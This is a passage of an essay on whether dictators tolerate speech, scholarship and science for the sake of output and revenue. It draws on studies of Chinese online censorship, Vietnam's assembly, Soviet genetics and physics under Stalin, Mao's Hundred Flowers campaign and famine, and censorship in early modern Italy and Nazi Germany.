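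This supports the case for civil liberties more than the case for dissent. Personal autonomy includes the freedom to move around the country, choose a job, run a business and decide whom to marry. A ruler could allow all of these and still close every opposition newspaper. He might even profit from them, since workers who can move to better jobs produce more taxable income. In a working paper, *Civil Liberties, the Unbundling of Institutions and Economic Growth*, BenYishay and Betancourt suggest that civil liberties may also indicate the rule of law or secure property. If so, part of the apparent effect of liberty is the effect of property rights that other indices measure badly.

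Blume and Voigt (2007), in *The Economic Effects of Human Rights*, set out to settle a disagreement among economists. Some hold that only property rights matter for growth and that basic human rights can make a legal system less efficient. Others favour rights that restrain the state and think rights to state support reduce income. A third group holds that people need rights of every kind to make productive use of what they have. Blume and Voigt divided rights into basic human rights, property rights, civil rights and emancipatory rights and compared their effects across countries.

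According to Czeglédi's summary of the results, property rights mattered most for growth. Each of the four groups of rights helped to explain either investment or total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital), but Blume and Voigt could not confirm that civil rights raise growth itself. The blog post *Human Rights and Welfare* (2007) gives more detail on the paper's 2004 version, in which basic human rights, such as freedom from torture, strongly increased the accumulation of physical capital, while civil and emancipatory rights raised productivity. The writer cites this against Posner's view that human rights had done little or nothing for human betterment, and remarks that someone who can be falsely imprisoned can also lose their property to whoever controls the courts.

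A ruler who wants investment has reason to stop arbitrary arrests, though investors may be satisfied if he stops arresting people like them.

Consistent with this, Czeglédi also found that the civil liberties score, when entered on its own, had no clear effect on how fast countries caught up with the United States. An index of economic freedom did have a clear effect, even after Czeglédi removed the part that measures courts and property rights.

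All of these indices depend on judgment. A Freedom House expert who knows that a country is prospering may score its liberties a little more generously, and one who has just read about a crackdown during a recession may score them less generously. Critics whom Czeglédi cites, among them the economist Edward Glaeser, argue that indices of institutions often record how a government has behaved rather than what constrains it. A dictator who happens to leave people alone can get a good score even though nothing stops him from changing his mind. Behaviour may be the right thing to measure when studying how a ruler weighs revenue against danger, but a critic of the ruler who wants to know whether he will still be safe next year needs to know about the constraints.

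### Academic freedom and patents

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs count higher education among the coordination goods, which they think do relatively little for growth. *Academic Freedom and Innovation*, a study of 157 countries between 1900 and 2015, suggests that they may have been wrong about growth, at least where research is concerned. According to R&D Today, a trade site, the researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in academic freedom increases the number of patents by 41% two years later, and the number of later patents citing each one by 29% after five years. The increase in citations suggests that the extra patents have some value.

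These effects are large, and the long period includes many countries whose universities gained or lost their freedom. The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of freedom with instrumental variables, which use only the changes in academic freedom that some outside factor can predict. Still, two years is a short time to free a university, do the research and file the patent. A new government that stops persecuting professors may also open the country to foreign firms in the same year, and patents would then rise even if the professors had not yet contributed anything.

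Patents are also hard to turn into revenue. In a country that files very few, 41% more patents may add almost nothing to output, and the ruler can still copy technology from abroad, as Czeglédi's account of imitation implies. The figure should matter more to a ruler whose country is close to the technological frontier and has less left to copy.

The academic freedom index gives each country a single score for each year, so it cannot show which scholars' freedom produced the patents. A ruler could not tell from it whether he would get the same 41% by freeing only the chemists or would need to free the historians and philosophers as well.

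## What censors remove and what they leave

A national score for free expression averages over many separate decisions about what people may say. Researchers have been able to observe individual decisions in China because censors there delete many posts only after they appear online.

### Reading posts before the censors do

In 2011 Chinese social media was spread over hundreds of local sites, some of which employed as many as 1,000 censors. Software blocked certain words, but writers found ways around it, such as writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official slogan "harmonious society". Censors therefore did most of the deleting by hand, usually within 24 hours of a post appearing.

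*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) relied on this delay. King, Pan and Roberts used programs to download posts from 1,382 sites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. Over six months they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

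Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. They deleted 24% on the topics the researchers had expected to be most sensitive and 16 or 17% on the rest, so topic alone did not explain much about which posts were deleted.

King and colleagues tested whether censors were removing criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies, or anything that could help people act together outside the government's control, even if it praised the government. The researchers found 87 surges of discussion and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having collective action potential if it involved a protest or a crowd, concerned someone who had organized one before, or aroused nationalist feelings that had led to protests in the past.

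During surges of posts about such events, censors deleted a larger share than at other times, by 27 percentage points on average. During surges about government policy or other news, they deleted a slightly smaller share. In three cases with potential for collective action (Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing), censors deleted about 80% of posts critical of the state and about 80% of those supporting it. On the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, they deleted about 10% of each.

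Some of the surviving posts were very harsh. One writer called Yulin's city government "shameless with greed". Another said that the Communist Party had broken its promise of democracy, and blamed Mao. Yet censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensating people for demolished homes. On one local site they also removed every post in support of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner with a record of organizing people, although the central government supported him.

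These results refine the idea of coordination goods, which treats free speech as a single thing that helps a ruler's opponents organize. Chinese censors apparently distinguished between kinds of speech, leaving most complaints alone and deleting comments about crowds. King and colleagues suggest that leaders can learn from the remaining complaints which officials and policies are making people angry, much as they learn from newspaper reports in Lorentzen's model.

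Censors also consistently removed pornography and criticism of censorship at a high rate. When students threw shoes at Fang Binxing, who designed the system that blocks foreign websites, posts about it disappeared. The censors may have been protecting themselves, since removing such criticism does not seem to have helped the country's leaders, who could have used complaints about bad censors just as they could use complaints about bad mayors.

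### Posting on a hundred sites

Tracking which posts disappear can miss censorship, because some sites review posts before anyone can read them. To get around this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote both supportive and critical posts about current events, and the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts.

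Four of the events had collective action potential, including a village protest over farmland that officials had taken to build a golf course, and an album in which Ai Weiwei described his imprisonment. Writing about one of these four instead of another current event raised a post's chance of being censored by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticizing the government instead of supporting it made no clear difference, even when posts named particular leaders.

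The experiment also measured review before publication, which the earlier study had missed. Two thirds of the sites used software to hold back some posts for review. The software held 40% of the researchers' submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked this way. The software relied on keywords and worked badly. For example, it delayed posts that praised a new anti-corruption policy because they contained the word "corruption".

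King and colleagues also looked for the limits of what censors would tolerate. Censors removed posts about a large protest in Hong Kong, or about a protest that spread only online, no more often than posts on other news. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the visit to argue about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The researchers collected 82,280 posts about it. Censors removed 18% of those that criticized Xi and 14% of those that supported him, a difference that could be due to chance.

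These findings shouldn't give dissidents too much comfort. Under the researchers' definition, news about anyone who has ever organized a protest can count as having collective action potential. Censors removed posts about Ai Weiwei's album on his time in prison, which could as easily be described as silencing a critic. Both studies also leave out bloggers whom the police arrested and essays that nobody dared to write. The treatment of an account with two short posts is a poor guide to how the government would treat a critic with a million readers.

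### Criticism that the government invited

Officials may have invited some of the criticism that censors left up. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to criticize policy proposals. Averaging invited and uninvited criticism together could make censors look more tolerant than they were.

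Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 critical posts respond to an official invitation and the other 40 do not. Censors delete 5% of the invited posts and 25% of the uninvited ones, or 13 in all. If they also delete 13% of supportive posts, criticism appears to have no effect on deletion, even though censors are five times as likely to delete an uninvited critical post as an invited one.

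After reanalysing the data and studying the government's instructions to censors, Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more conservative version of the original thesis. Their objection probably matters less for the experiment, because its topics included a stock market crash and the investigation of a provincial vice-governor, and the government was probably not consulting the public about either.

Consultation campaigns fit what He and Warren call authoritarian deliberation, which is real debate on questions the ruler has chosen. He and Warren distinguish taking part in government, for example by arguing over which roads a township should build, from taking part in decisions about the regime itself. Chinese officials have encouraged the first in many places without allowing the second. Criticizing a draft law during a consultation therefore gives a person no general right to criticize. That person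 may have no protection if they repeat the complaint a month after the consultation closes, or if they ask why only one party writes the laws.

That last question may be riskier than the 2013 and 2014 studies suggest. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of what determines media censorship in China, found that censors treat criticism of the Party's rule more severely than criticism of the government's performance. It also cites earlier research concluding that the Party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime".

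King and colleagues did not calculate separate deletion rates for these two kinds of criticism. They counted both attacks on a city government and attacks on one-party rule as critical. If attacks on city governments are much more common, the average deletion rate is a poor guide to the rate for attacks on one-party rule. In August 2013, after the *People's Daily* had condemned constitutional government, they collected 9,850 posts about political reform and found many uncensored ones that called for competition between parties. But they give no deletion rate for such posts, so it is unclear how many others censors had deleted.

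All of this evidence dates from 2011 to 2013. The decline of investigative reporting under Xi suggests that Chinese critics may have had more freedom then than they have had since.

### Vietnamese delegates with a larger audience

Delegates in Vietnam's National Assembly question government ministers, sometimes sharply. Foreign donors have hoped that publicity would make such assemblies work better, as it can in democracies, where voters punish lazy representatives. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested this by choosing delegates at random and publishing their records in an online newspaper.

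Publicity had no overall effect on what delegates did. But where many people used the internet and could read the profiles, delegates with profiles took less part in the question sessions and were less likely to be re-elected. In a one-party state, the Party decides who may stand, so a delegate has more to lose by displeasing it than to gain by pleasing his constituents. Questioning a minister was safer when few people outside the chamber knew about it.

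*Sunshine Works* (2013), a comment published by the World Bank, disputes this reading. It reports that the delegates who received publicity already differed from the others before the experiment began. It also calculates that the original results imply a small positive effect of publicity in the conditions where more than 80% of delegates worked, though this effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It finds that delegates from places with more internet use spoke more critically in general.

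The harmful effect therefore rests on a minority of delegates, and random assignment gives less support to a result of this kind. It lets us identify what publicity did, but not why the effect differed in well-connected provinces, which are also richer and more urban. The finding is still plausible, because officials who tolerate a complaint in a closed room have more to fear when the public can hear it.

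### Students who could read anything

If a larger audience makes criticism dangerous, it matters how many people would read forbidden material if they could. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing in November 2015. Some already paid for software that gets around China's block on foreign websites. The researchers gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast service of this kind, which normally cost 25 dollars a month.

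Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received the software without further encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated their account within a week. Active users mostly used the software for Google and social media, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

Other students also received encouragement for four months. Newsletters about foreign news sites came first and had little effect. Four quizzes followed, which paid 2.50 dollars for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The students began reading the site, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. The lasting increase averaged only 3.4 minutes a week per student in this group, but they read more when the site carried news that Chinese outlets had suppressed.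 When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it.

So fear was probably not the main reason the others had stayed away, since $2.50 is too little to justify a serious risk. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. After reading some, the students valued it more and trusted domestic outlets less.

Their opinions changed a good deal too. Their trust in the central government fell by 1.58 points on a ten-point scale, and they became more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change. They talked about politics more but were no more likely to say that they had joined protests. But the share who intended to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21% among the other students.

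In this case a ruler's interest in output may favour censorship, because graduates who emigrate pay their taxes elsewhere. The students with the extra news also became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They expected growth of 5.9% in 2017, compared with 6.8% among the other students, and a lower stock market at the end of the year. Their forecast for the Shanghai index was about 260 points too low, while the other students' forecast was about 56 points too high. One year's stock prices are weak evidence of who was better informed, but a ruler who wants people to invest could see the pessimism as a reason to censor.

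News also spread slowly between students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a suppressed event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. From these figures, Chen and Yang estimate that the government could allow many more students uncensored access without the news reaching everyone. But they estimate that if someone also encouraged all the students with access to read foreign news, enough would do so to inform the entire student population.

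This helps explain why there are so many ways around the block on foreign websites. During the experiment, the Chinese government could have disrupted the software far more than it did, and Chen and Yang presume that it held back because many businesses needed the connection. It did shut off some of the cheaper services at politically important times, such as the annual meeting of the national legislature. The ruler's interest in output therefore protected a channel for free inquiry, but few people used it for politics. A teacher or editor who persuaded people to use it would be more of a threat to the ruler than the channel itself.

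The students came from elite universities, and Chen and Yang warn that other Chinese people might respond differently. They tracked only roommates, so news may have spread further than they measured.

### Speech about the economy

If a ruler protects whatever raises output, reports on prices, jobs and investment should be among the safest kinds of speech. In 2011 they mostly were. Censors left discussion of rising food and electricity prices largely alone, and in the 2013 experiment, they were no more likely to censor posts that criticized the government over a stock market crash than posts that supported it.

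Economic usefulness did not protect speech once a crowd was involved. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted posts about it. A government might reasonably want to stop such a rumour, but the censors also deleted posts about children poisoned with lead by a battery manufacturer's factories, after villagers had gathered to demand answers. The government would have benefited from knowing about this real harm to future workers.

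In recent years the authorities have also restricted ordinary economic commentary. In June 2023 Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, suspended the popular finance writer Wu Xiaobo and accused him of spreading harmful negative information about the stock market. In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's true growth might have averaged about 2% in the previous few years, less than half the official rate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi ordered an investigation and that the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public.

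Official figures have disappeared too. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported in the summer of 2023 that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 had reached a record 21.3%. In August it stopped publishing the figure, saying it needed to improve its methods. When publication resumed the following January, the new series left out students who were looking for work, and the rate for December was 14.9%. Leaving students out is defensible, but the bureau could have kept publishing the old series while it prepared the new one, instead of stopping right after a record high.

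This fits Hollyer and colleagues' argument that published economic data make mass protest easier. But youth unemployment figures also help firms decide where to hire and students decide what to study, and both lose that help when publication stops. The ruler loses less, because his statisticians can still collect the numbers for him. But he becomes less well informed if economists are afraid to tell him the numbers are wrong, as Gao tried to tell his audience.

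Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how such silence affects output. The labor that censorship requires is easier to estimate, and it is small. King and colleagues set up a small site to learn how the system worked, and a software company advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimate that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. They also cite estimates of up to 50,000 internet police and 300,000 people who post comments on the government's behalf. Even if all of them had worked full time, they would have made up less than a thousandth of China's workforce. This count leaves out the harm to people who need what the censors block, such as scientists who cannot reach Google Scholar without special software.

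### Switching off the internet

A government that can't remove dangerous posts quickly may shut down the whole network. Egypt did this for five days in early 2011, during the protests against Hosni Mubarak. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at 18 million dollars a day, a rate equal to 3 or 4% of national income. The estimate covers lost telephone and internet business but not the losses of tourism firms, call centres and online shops that depended on those services.

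In the small model of a ruler's tolerance, even a slight reduction in his risk of losing power justifies such a loss. Losing 3.5% of output for five days comes to about 0.05% of a year's output, and the ruler's revenue falls in the same proportion. If his rule is worth ten years' revenue, as in the earlier example, a shutdown that lowers his chance of losing power by one in 20,000 is worth the loss. If the true loss were twenty times the OECD's figure, a reduction of one in 1,000 would be enough.

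Lost output gives a ruler facing a crowd in the capital little reason to keep the network on. A better reason is that a shutdown may not work. Mubarak fell nine days after Egypt's connection returned, and people who cannot get news at home may go out to look for it.

Longer shutdowns don't change the calculation much. In January 2026, also during mass protests, Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for weeks. At Egypt's rate of loss, a month offline would cost a ruler about 0.3% of a year's revenue, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced his chance of losing power by about three in 10,000. Iranian businesses probably depended on the internet much more in 2026 than Egyptian ones did in 2011, but even at ten times that rate of loss, the shutdown would need to lower his risk by only about three in 1,000.

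## Science and criticism under dictators

A ruler loses little from a few weeks without the internet, but losing a whole science can reduce harvests or hold back weapons development for decades. If rulers protect any inquiry for its results, it should be research that helps feed or arm the country. After the Second World War, Joseph Stalin wanted both more food and an atomic bomb. He nevertheless approved the suppression of genetics in August 1948, though his officials dropped a campaign against physics the following spring.

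### Why Stalin banned genetics

David Holloway (2017), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, says the Soviet Union may have spent more of its national income on research and development in the 1930s than any other country. The Communist Party expected results in return. At a conference in March 1936, speakers condemned the physicist Abram Ioffe for doing too little to help industry, and in December geneticists and plant breeders were accused of doing too little to help farming. Agriculture was in crisis because the government had forced peasants into collective farms, and millions of people had died in the famine that followed.

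The agronomist Trofim Lysenko promised better yields from simple methods. He rejected genetics and held that plants can pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The police arrested his main opponent, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison.

After the war Lysenko nearly lost his dominant position. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the Party, joined Lysenko's critics. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side. According to Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky's *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019), Lysenko then organized a special session of the agricultural academy with Stalin's approval, held from 31 July to 7 August. He kept the preparations secret, and most of his critics did not attend. Stalin had edited Lysenko's report, and at the final session Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved it. The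 state banned genetics research, and according to Gordin's *Lysenko unemployed*, the ban lasted until 1965, twelve years after Stalin's death.

Geneticists did not threaten Stalin's rule, so he was not giving up output for his own safety when he backed Lysenko against them. Holloway suggests that Lysenko offered what the farms seemed to need. The geneticists' hybrid varieties required fresh seed every year, which officials could not reliably deliver in a chaotic countryside. Lysenko's methods, whose results hardly anyone checked, needed no yearly deliveries, and recommending them did not imply that collective farming had been a mistake.

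If this is right, Stalin banned genetics partly because he wanted more grain. He protected whichever science he believed would raise output, and few people could safely tell him he had chosen wrongly. The historian Loren Graham, whose book is the subject of MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science*, thinks Lysenko fell in the 1960s because Western farmers were outperforming Soviet ones and the evidence about genes had become irrefutable. By then the ban had lasted well over a decade.

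### The physics conference that never met

Within months of Lysenko's victory, Soviet officials were planning a national conference on physics. Critics said relativity and quantum mechanics promoted idealism, the view that reality depends on the mind, which conflicted with the Party's materialist philosophy. The dispute was also about jobs. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences for controlling journals and money, and they learned from Lysenko's success how to attack it.

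The organizing committee held 41 sessions in about three months. Some members searched their colleagues' books for idealism. As the Party's campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of whom were Jewish, intensified, they also looked for admiration of the West. The draft resolution accused Ioffe and Lev Landau of grovelling to the West and criticized other physicists for spreading idealistic ideas. It also called for more graduate students and research funds for the universities.

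The resolution did not ban any theory, so the comparison with genetics is imperfect. If the conference had met, some of the country's best physicists might have lost their positions while students continued to learn quantum mechanics.

A conference of Soviet physicists was due to open on 21 March 1949 with about 600 participants, but officials called it off days beforehand. The usual explanation is that Stalin needed the physicists for the bomb. Igor Golovin, who worked under the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, told a colleague that Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the project, had proposed a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics. By Golovin's account, Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design depended on both theories, and Beria reported this to Stalin. *Stalin and the Bomb*, a 1995 review in The American Spectator, presents the best-known ending as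 fact: Stalin orders Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since they can always be shot later.

Holloway calls the explanation plausible but says no documentary evidence supports it. The surviving papers suggest a more ordinary one. On 2 April, after the original date had passed, the minister of higher education proposed 10 May. A week later the Party's Secretariat considered a note from its head of propaganda, who said the meeting was badly prepared and recommended postponing it, without suggesting a date. The Secretariat approved his wording, apparently with little discussion, and nobody revived the plan. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai's brother, had signed the earlier proposals but not the new one, and he was apparently present that day on other business. He may have arranged the delay.

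Nothing in these papers shows that Stalin or Beria took part in the decision, and Kurchatov had less influence than he would after his first bomb test in August 1949. But a private conversation would leave no record, and physicists certainly used the argument about the bomb at other times. In 1952 leading nuclear scientists wrote to Beria that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the teaching of physics and so the atomic project. Vizgin (1999) argues that physicists used this "nuclear shield" effectively throughout the 1940s and 1950s and saved their science from the fate of biology.

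The need for physicists on the bomb project did not stop the campaign from starting. The crash programme had begun in 1945, three years before officials planned the conference. Time magazine reported in that period that the Soviet Union had left its physicists alone because it needed them for the bomb, but was now forcing them to conform too.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls gives another explanation, which does not depend on the bomb. In his review of Holloway's history of the project in The New York Review of Books, he points out that physics had already survived a strong attack by Marxist philosophers in the 1930s, before anyone was building a bomb. He credits the courage of physicists such as Yakov Frenkel and Igor Tamm, and the lack of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko among them.

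Peierls thinks the atom bomb protected Soviet physicists after the war. When official antisemitism worsened in Stalin's last months, the authorities spared the Jewish physicists they needed, and Landau joked that the bomb had at last proved to be a defensive weapon. But this protection depended on the project's success. Stalin and Beria had a list of its scientific leaders to arrest if the tests failed.

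Usefulness does not reliably predict which other sciences Stalin favoured. In June 1950 he intervened in linguistics, where the followers of Nikolai Marr had built an anti-Western doctrine much as Lysenko had in biology. This time Stalin supported the conventional comparative linguists, whose work had no agricultural or military use. He wrote that "no science can develop and flourish without a battle of opinions", although he had ended such a battle in biology two years earlier.

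### Freedom or money

Graham asks whether political freedom or financial support matters more for the survival of science. He says the Soviet Union repressed science atrociously but supported it more generously, relative to national resources, than any other country in history. Judging by the results, he concludes that "the support counted for more than the repression".

His answer is discouraging for a ruler's critics, because it means the ruler can pay scientists for much of what he wants without giving them political freedom. Holloway agrees that Soviet science flourished, and attributes this partly to generous funding, strong secondary schools and the high value placed on science. In 1951 the atomic project alone employed more than 600,000 people.

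The Soviet Union never overtook the West in technology, even in the military field, which had the highest priority. Officials tended to withhold support from an original idea until someone could show that Western scientists were working on something similar. Such caution does less harm in a country that is catching up. For example, Kurchatov had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and knew that the design would work. *Freedom and physics*, in Physics Today, argues that physics can flourish without political freedom, as it has in the Soviet Union and China, but that it will achieve less than it could where unelected politicians control the money.

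Graham's conclusion seems sound for physics but much weaker for biology. Sputnik is easy to see, but nobody can count the discoveries Soviet geneticists would have made without repression. State support also made that repression worse by giving Lysenko posts to hand out and institutes to run.

### A hundred flowers

In 1956 China's Communist Party needed scientists and engineers to industrialize the country, but many of them distrusted the Party. That May its leader, Mao Zedong, adopted the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom, let a hundred schools of thought contend", which promised more freedom in the arts and sciences. Genetics benefited early. Chinese biology had for several years followed Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics, but at a conference in Qingdao in August 1956, geneticists regained the right to teach and do research in their field.

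Mao then invited criticism of the Party itself. In a speech in February 1957 he distinguished disagreements among the people, which persuasion could settle, from conflicts with enemies. Most intellectuals stayed cautious until the spring, when the Party formally asked outsiders to help it correct its faults. For about five weeks they complained about arrogant and incompetent officials, and some went on to question the Party's monopoly on power. Chu Anping, the editor of the *Guangming Daily*, objected that the Party treated the whole country as its own property. Students at Peking University covered walls with posters.

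On 8 June an editorial in the *People's Daily* announced a counterattack. The version of Mao's February speech printed later that month included new tests for acceptable criticism, such as whether it strengthened the Party's leadership. People who had spoken in May had therefore broken rules that Mao published in June. The Party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists". Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. The Party removed the label from about 300,000 of them between 1959 and 1964, but the rest kept it until at least 1978.

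Mao later said he had meant to lure his enemies into the open. The historian Roderick MacFarquhar, in the first volume of *The Origins of the Cultural Revolution* (1974), argues instead that Mao expected mild criticism and misjudged how people felt. The dates suggest that both accounts are partly right. By mid-May, Mao was telling senior officials to let the rightists keep talking for a while, so the last three weeks were a trap even if the original invitation was sincere.

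Critics had no way to tell which it was. The episode also deprived Mao of information he would badly need within two years, since anyone who had watched it would think carefully before reporting bad news to him again.

### Famine and the free press

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly and merge farms into huge communes. Officials told farmers to plant crops very close together, a practice that drew on Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. Local leaders reported impossibly large harvests, and agronomists who knew better had just seen critics punished. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed.

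The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that a free press could have prevented the famine in China. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he says that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because newspapers report where people are starving, and elections and public criticism give the government a strong motive to act. China's leaders had neither that information nor that motive. Sen says that at the height of the famine they believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

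Sen quotes a 1962 speech in which Mao told officials that without democracy they could not know what was happening below them. Sen observes that Mao valued democracy there only as a source of information and overlooked the pressure it puts on leaders.

In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap. Private criticism from a loyal colleague should be the safest kind for a ruler to hear, because it cannot help a crowd organize. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's doubts. The famine was at its worst the following year. On Olson's argument, Mao had a strong reason to keep his taxpayers alive, because he had ruled for a decade and expected to go on ruling.

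Sen himself points out limits to his claim. Independent India has avoided famines on this scale, but ordinary hunger and disease have killed enormous numbers of people there. Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's higher death rate in normal times caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. A free press protects people best from sudden and visible disasters, because chronic malnutrition seldom makes news or embarrasses ministers as a famine does.

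Meng, Qian and Yared asked why people starved when the country had grown enough to feed them. They found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the pattern in normal years. They argue that this happened because the government set each region's grain levy in advance from its past harvests, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the levy when harvests fell.

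To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two districts have equal populations and each needs 100 tonnes of grain to live on. One normally harvests 200 tonnes and the other 120. The government plans to leave each district 110 tonnes, so it sets levies of 90 and 10. Then both harvests fall by 15%, to 170 and 102. The levies stay the same, so the more productive district keeps only 80 tonnes and the other keeps 92. People in both districts go hungry, and the productive district suffers more, although together they grew 272 tonnes and need only 200.

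Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility accounted for roughly a third to two fifths of the deaths. The government relied on past figures instead of current reports because villages could keep more grain by reporting a poor harvest, while ambitious officials could win praise by reporting a good one. Reporters outside the Party's control might have shown the government which levies to cut. Their reports would probably have come too late to change the first collections in the autumn of 1959, but people went on starving for more than a year after that.

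### What suppression does to scholarship

Stalin and Mao were extreme rulers, so their cases do not show how much research more ordinary suppression destroys. Researchers have measured this loss by counting books and scholars.

The Catholic Church issued its first Roman list of forbidden books in 1559. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They measured each scholar's output by counting publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. The median for Italian scholars fell from 93 publications in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole fell only from 53 to 51.

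The censors' lists included the most prominent authors. In the earlier period, the median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar, but in the later one only about six times as many. Blasutto and de la Croix think the ratio fell partly because talented people moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, a capable mathematician, gave up mathematics for church law.

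To separate the Church's influence from other causes, researchers built a model in which scholars learn from the previous generation's books and choose between conformist and non-conformist work. Banning a book therefore also harms later scholars, who cannot learn from it. In the model, censoring 18% of non-conformist books was enough to reduce the share of non-conformist authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. If that applied evenly, a scholar with 27 publications would have had about 110. The move to safer subjects explains half of the effect. The fall in Italian incomes had about a quarter as much influence as censorship.

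These figures depend heavily on the model. It accounts for falling incomes, but it may attribute to censorship some of the harm done by Italy's plagues, wars and restrictive guilds. Counting later editions also makes a banned author look less productive than he was. Still, the loss built up over generations, so no pope would have seen much of it in his own reign. Papal policy also changed over time. In 1533 Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun and liked it, but in 1616 the Church condemned it as absurd and heretical.

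In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that let it dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Some departments lost more than half of their members and others lost none, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them.

In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did much worse if their department had lost good professors. A one-standard-deviation fall in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish a dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no sign that scientists who kept their jobs became less productive after losing eminent colleagues.

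*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals of scientists with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. So money can replace a laboratory much faster than it can replace the people who worked there. Stalin kept most of his physicists alive and at work, and they could not emigrate. This may be one reason his repression did less damage to Soviet physics than Graham's comparison suggests similar repression would do elsewhere.

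The scholars Germany lost also helped its enemies. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) estimates that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who fled to the United States. But the Nazis chose their victims mainly by ancestry, so these studies measure the effects of losing scholars, not what happens when scholars stay but are forbidden to publish their conclusions.

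*Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses records of 800,000 translations to examine how translation changed after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe. Translations from Western languages into those of the former communist countries increased fivefold and reached Western levels. Translations between the communist countries' languages fell by two thirds, presumably because the state had paid for many that few people wanted to read.

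After communism fell, scientific translations caught up fully with Western levels, while translations in fields such as history caught up only partly. Readers in communist countries had therefore been short of scientific books too, which would be unlikely if their governments had let in useful books and kept out only dangerous ones. Some of this shortage was probably due to planners' choices and a lack of foreign currency. Soviet scientists could also follow Western work through journals, even in the decades when they could hardly travel. The remaining gap in history suggests that local readers were less interested in Western history books, so censorship cannot explain all of the earlier gap in that field either.

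### Whom rulers spared

While Mao was punishing the critics of 1957, the Party protected some scientists. Zhang Jingfu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appealed to Mao on their behalf, and in September the Central Committee told officials to treat accomplished natural scientists leniently. Writers and social scientists had no comparable protection.

Working in a useful subject did not reliably protect scientists who criticized the government. In 1957, Huang Wanli, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua University, argued that silt would ruin the government's planned dam at Sanmenxia on the Yellow River. He also published a story that mocked officials over a badly built road. The Party labelled him a rightist. The reservoir began filling in 1960, and silt soon forced engineers to rebuild the dam. Heeding Huang's warning would have saved the government a great deal of money,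 but its leaders would have had to admit that their project was a mistake.

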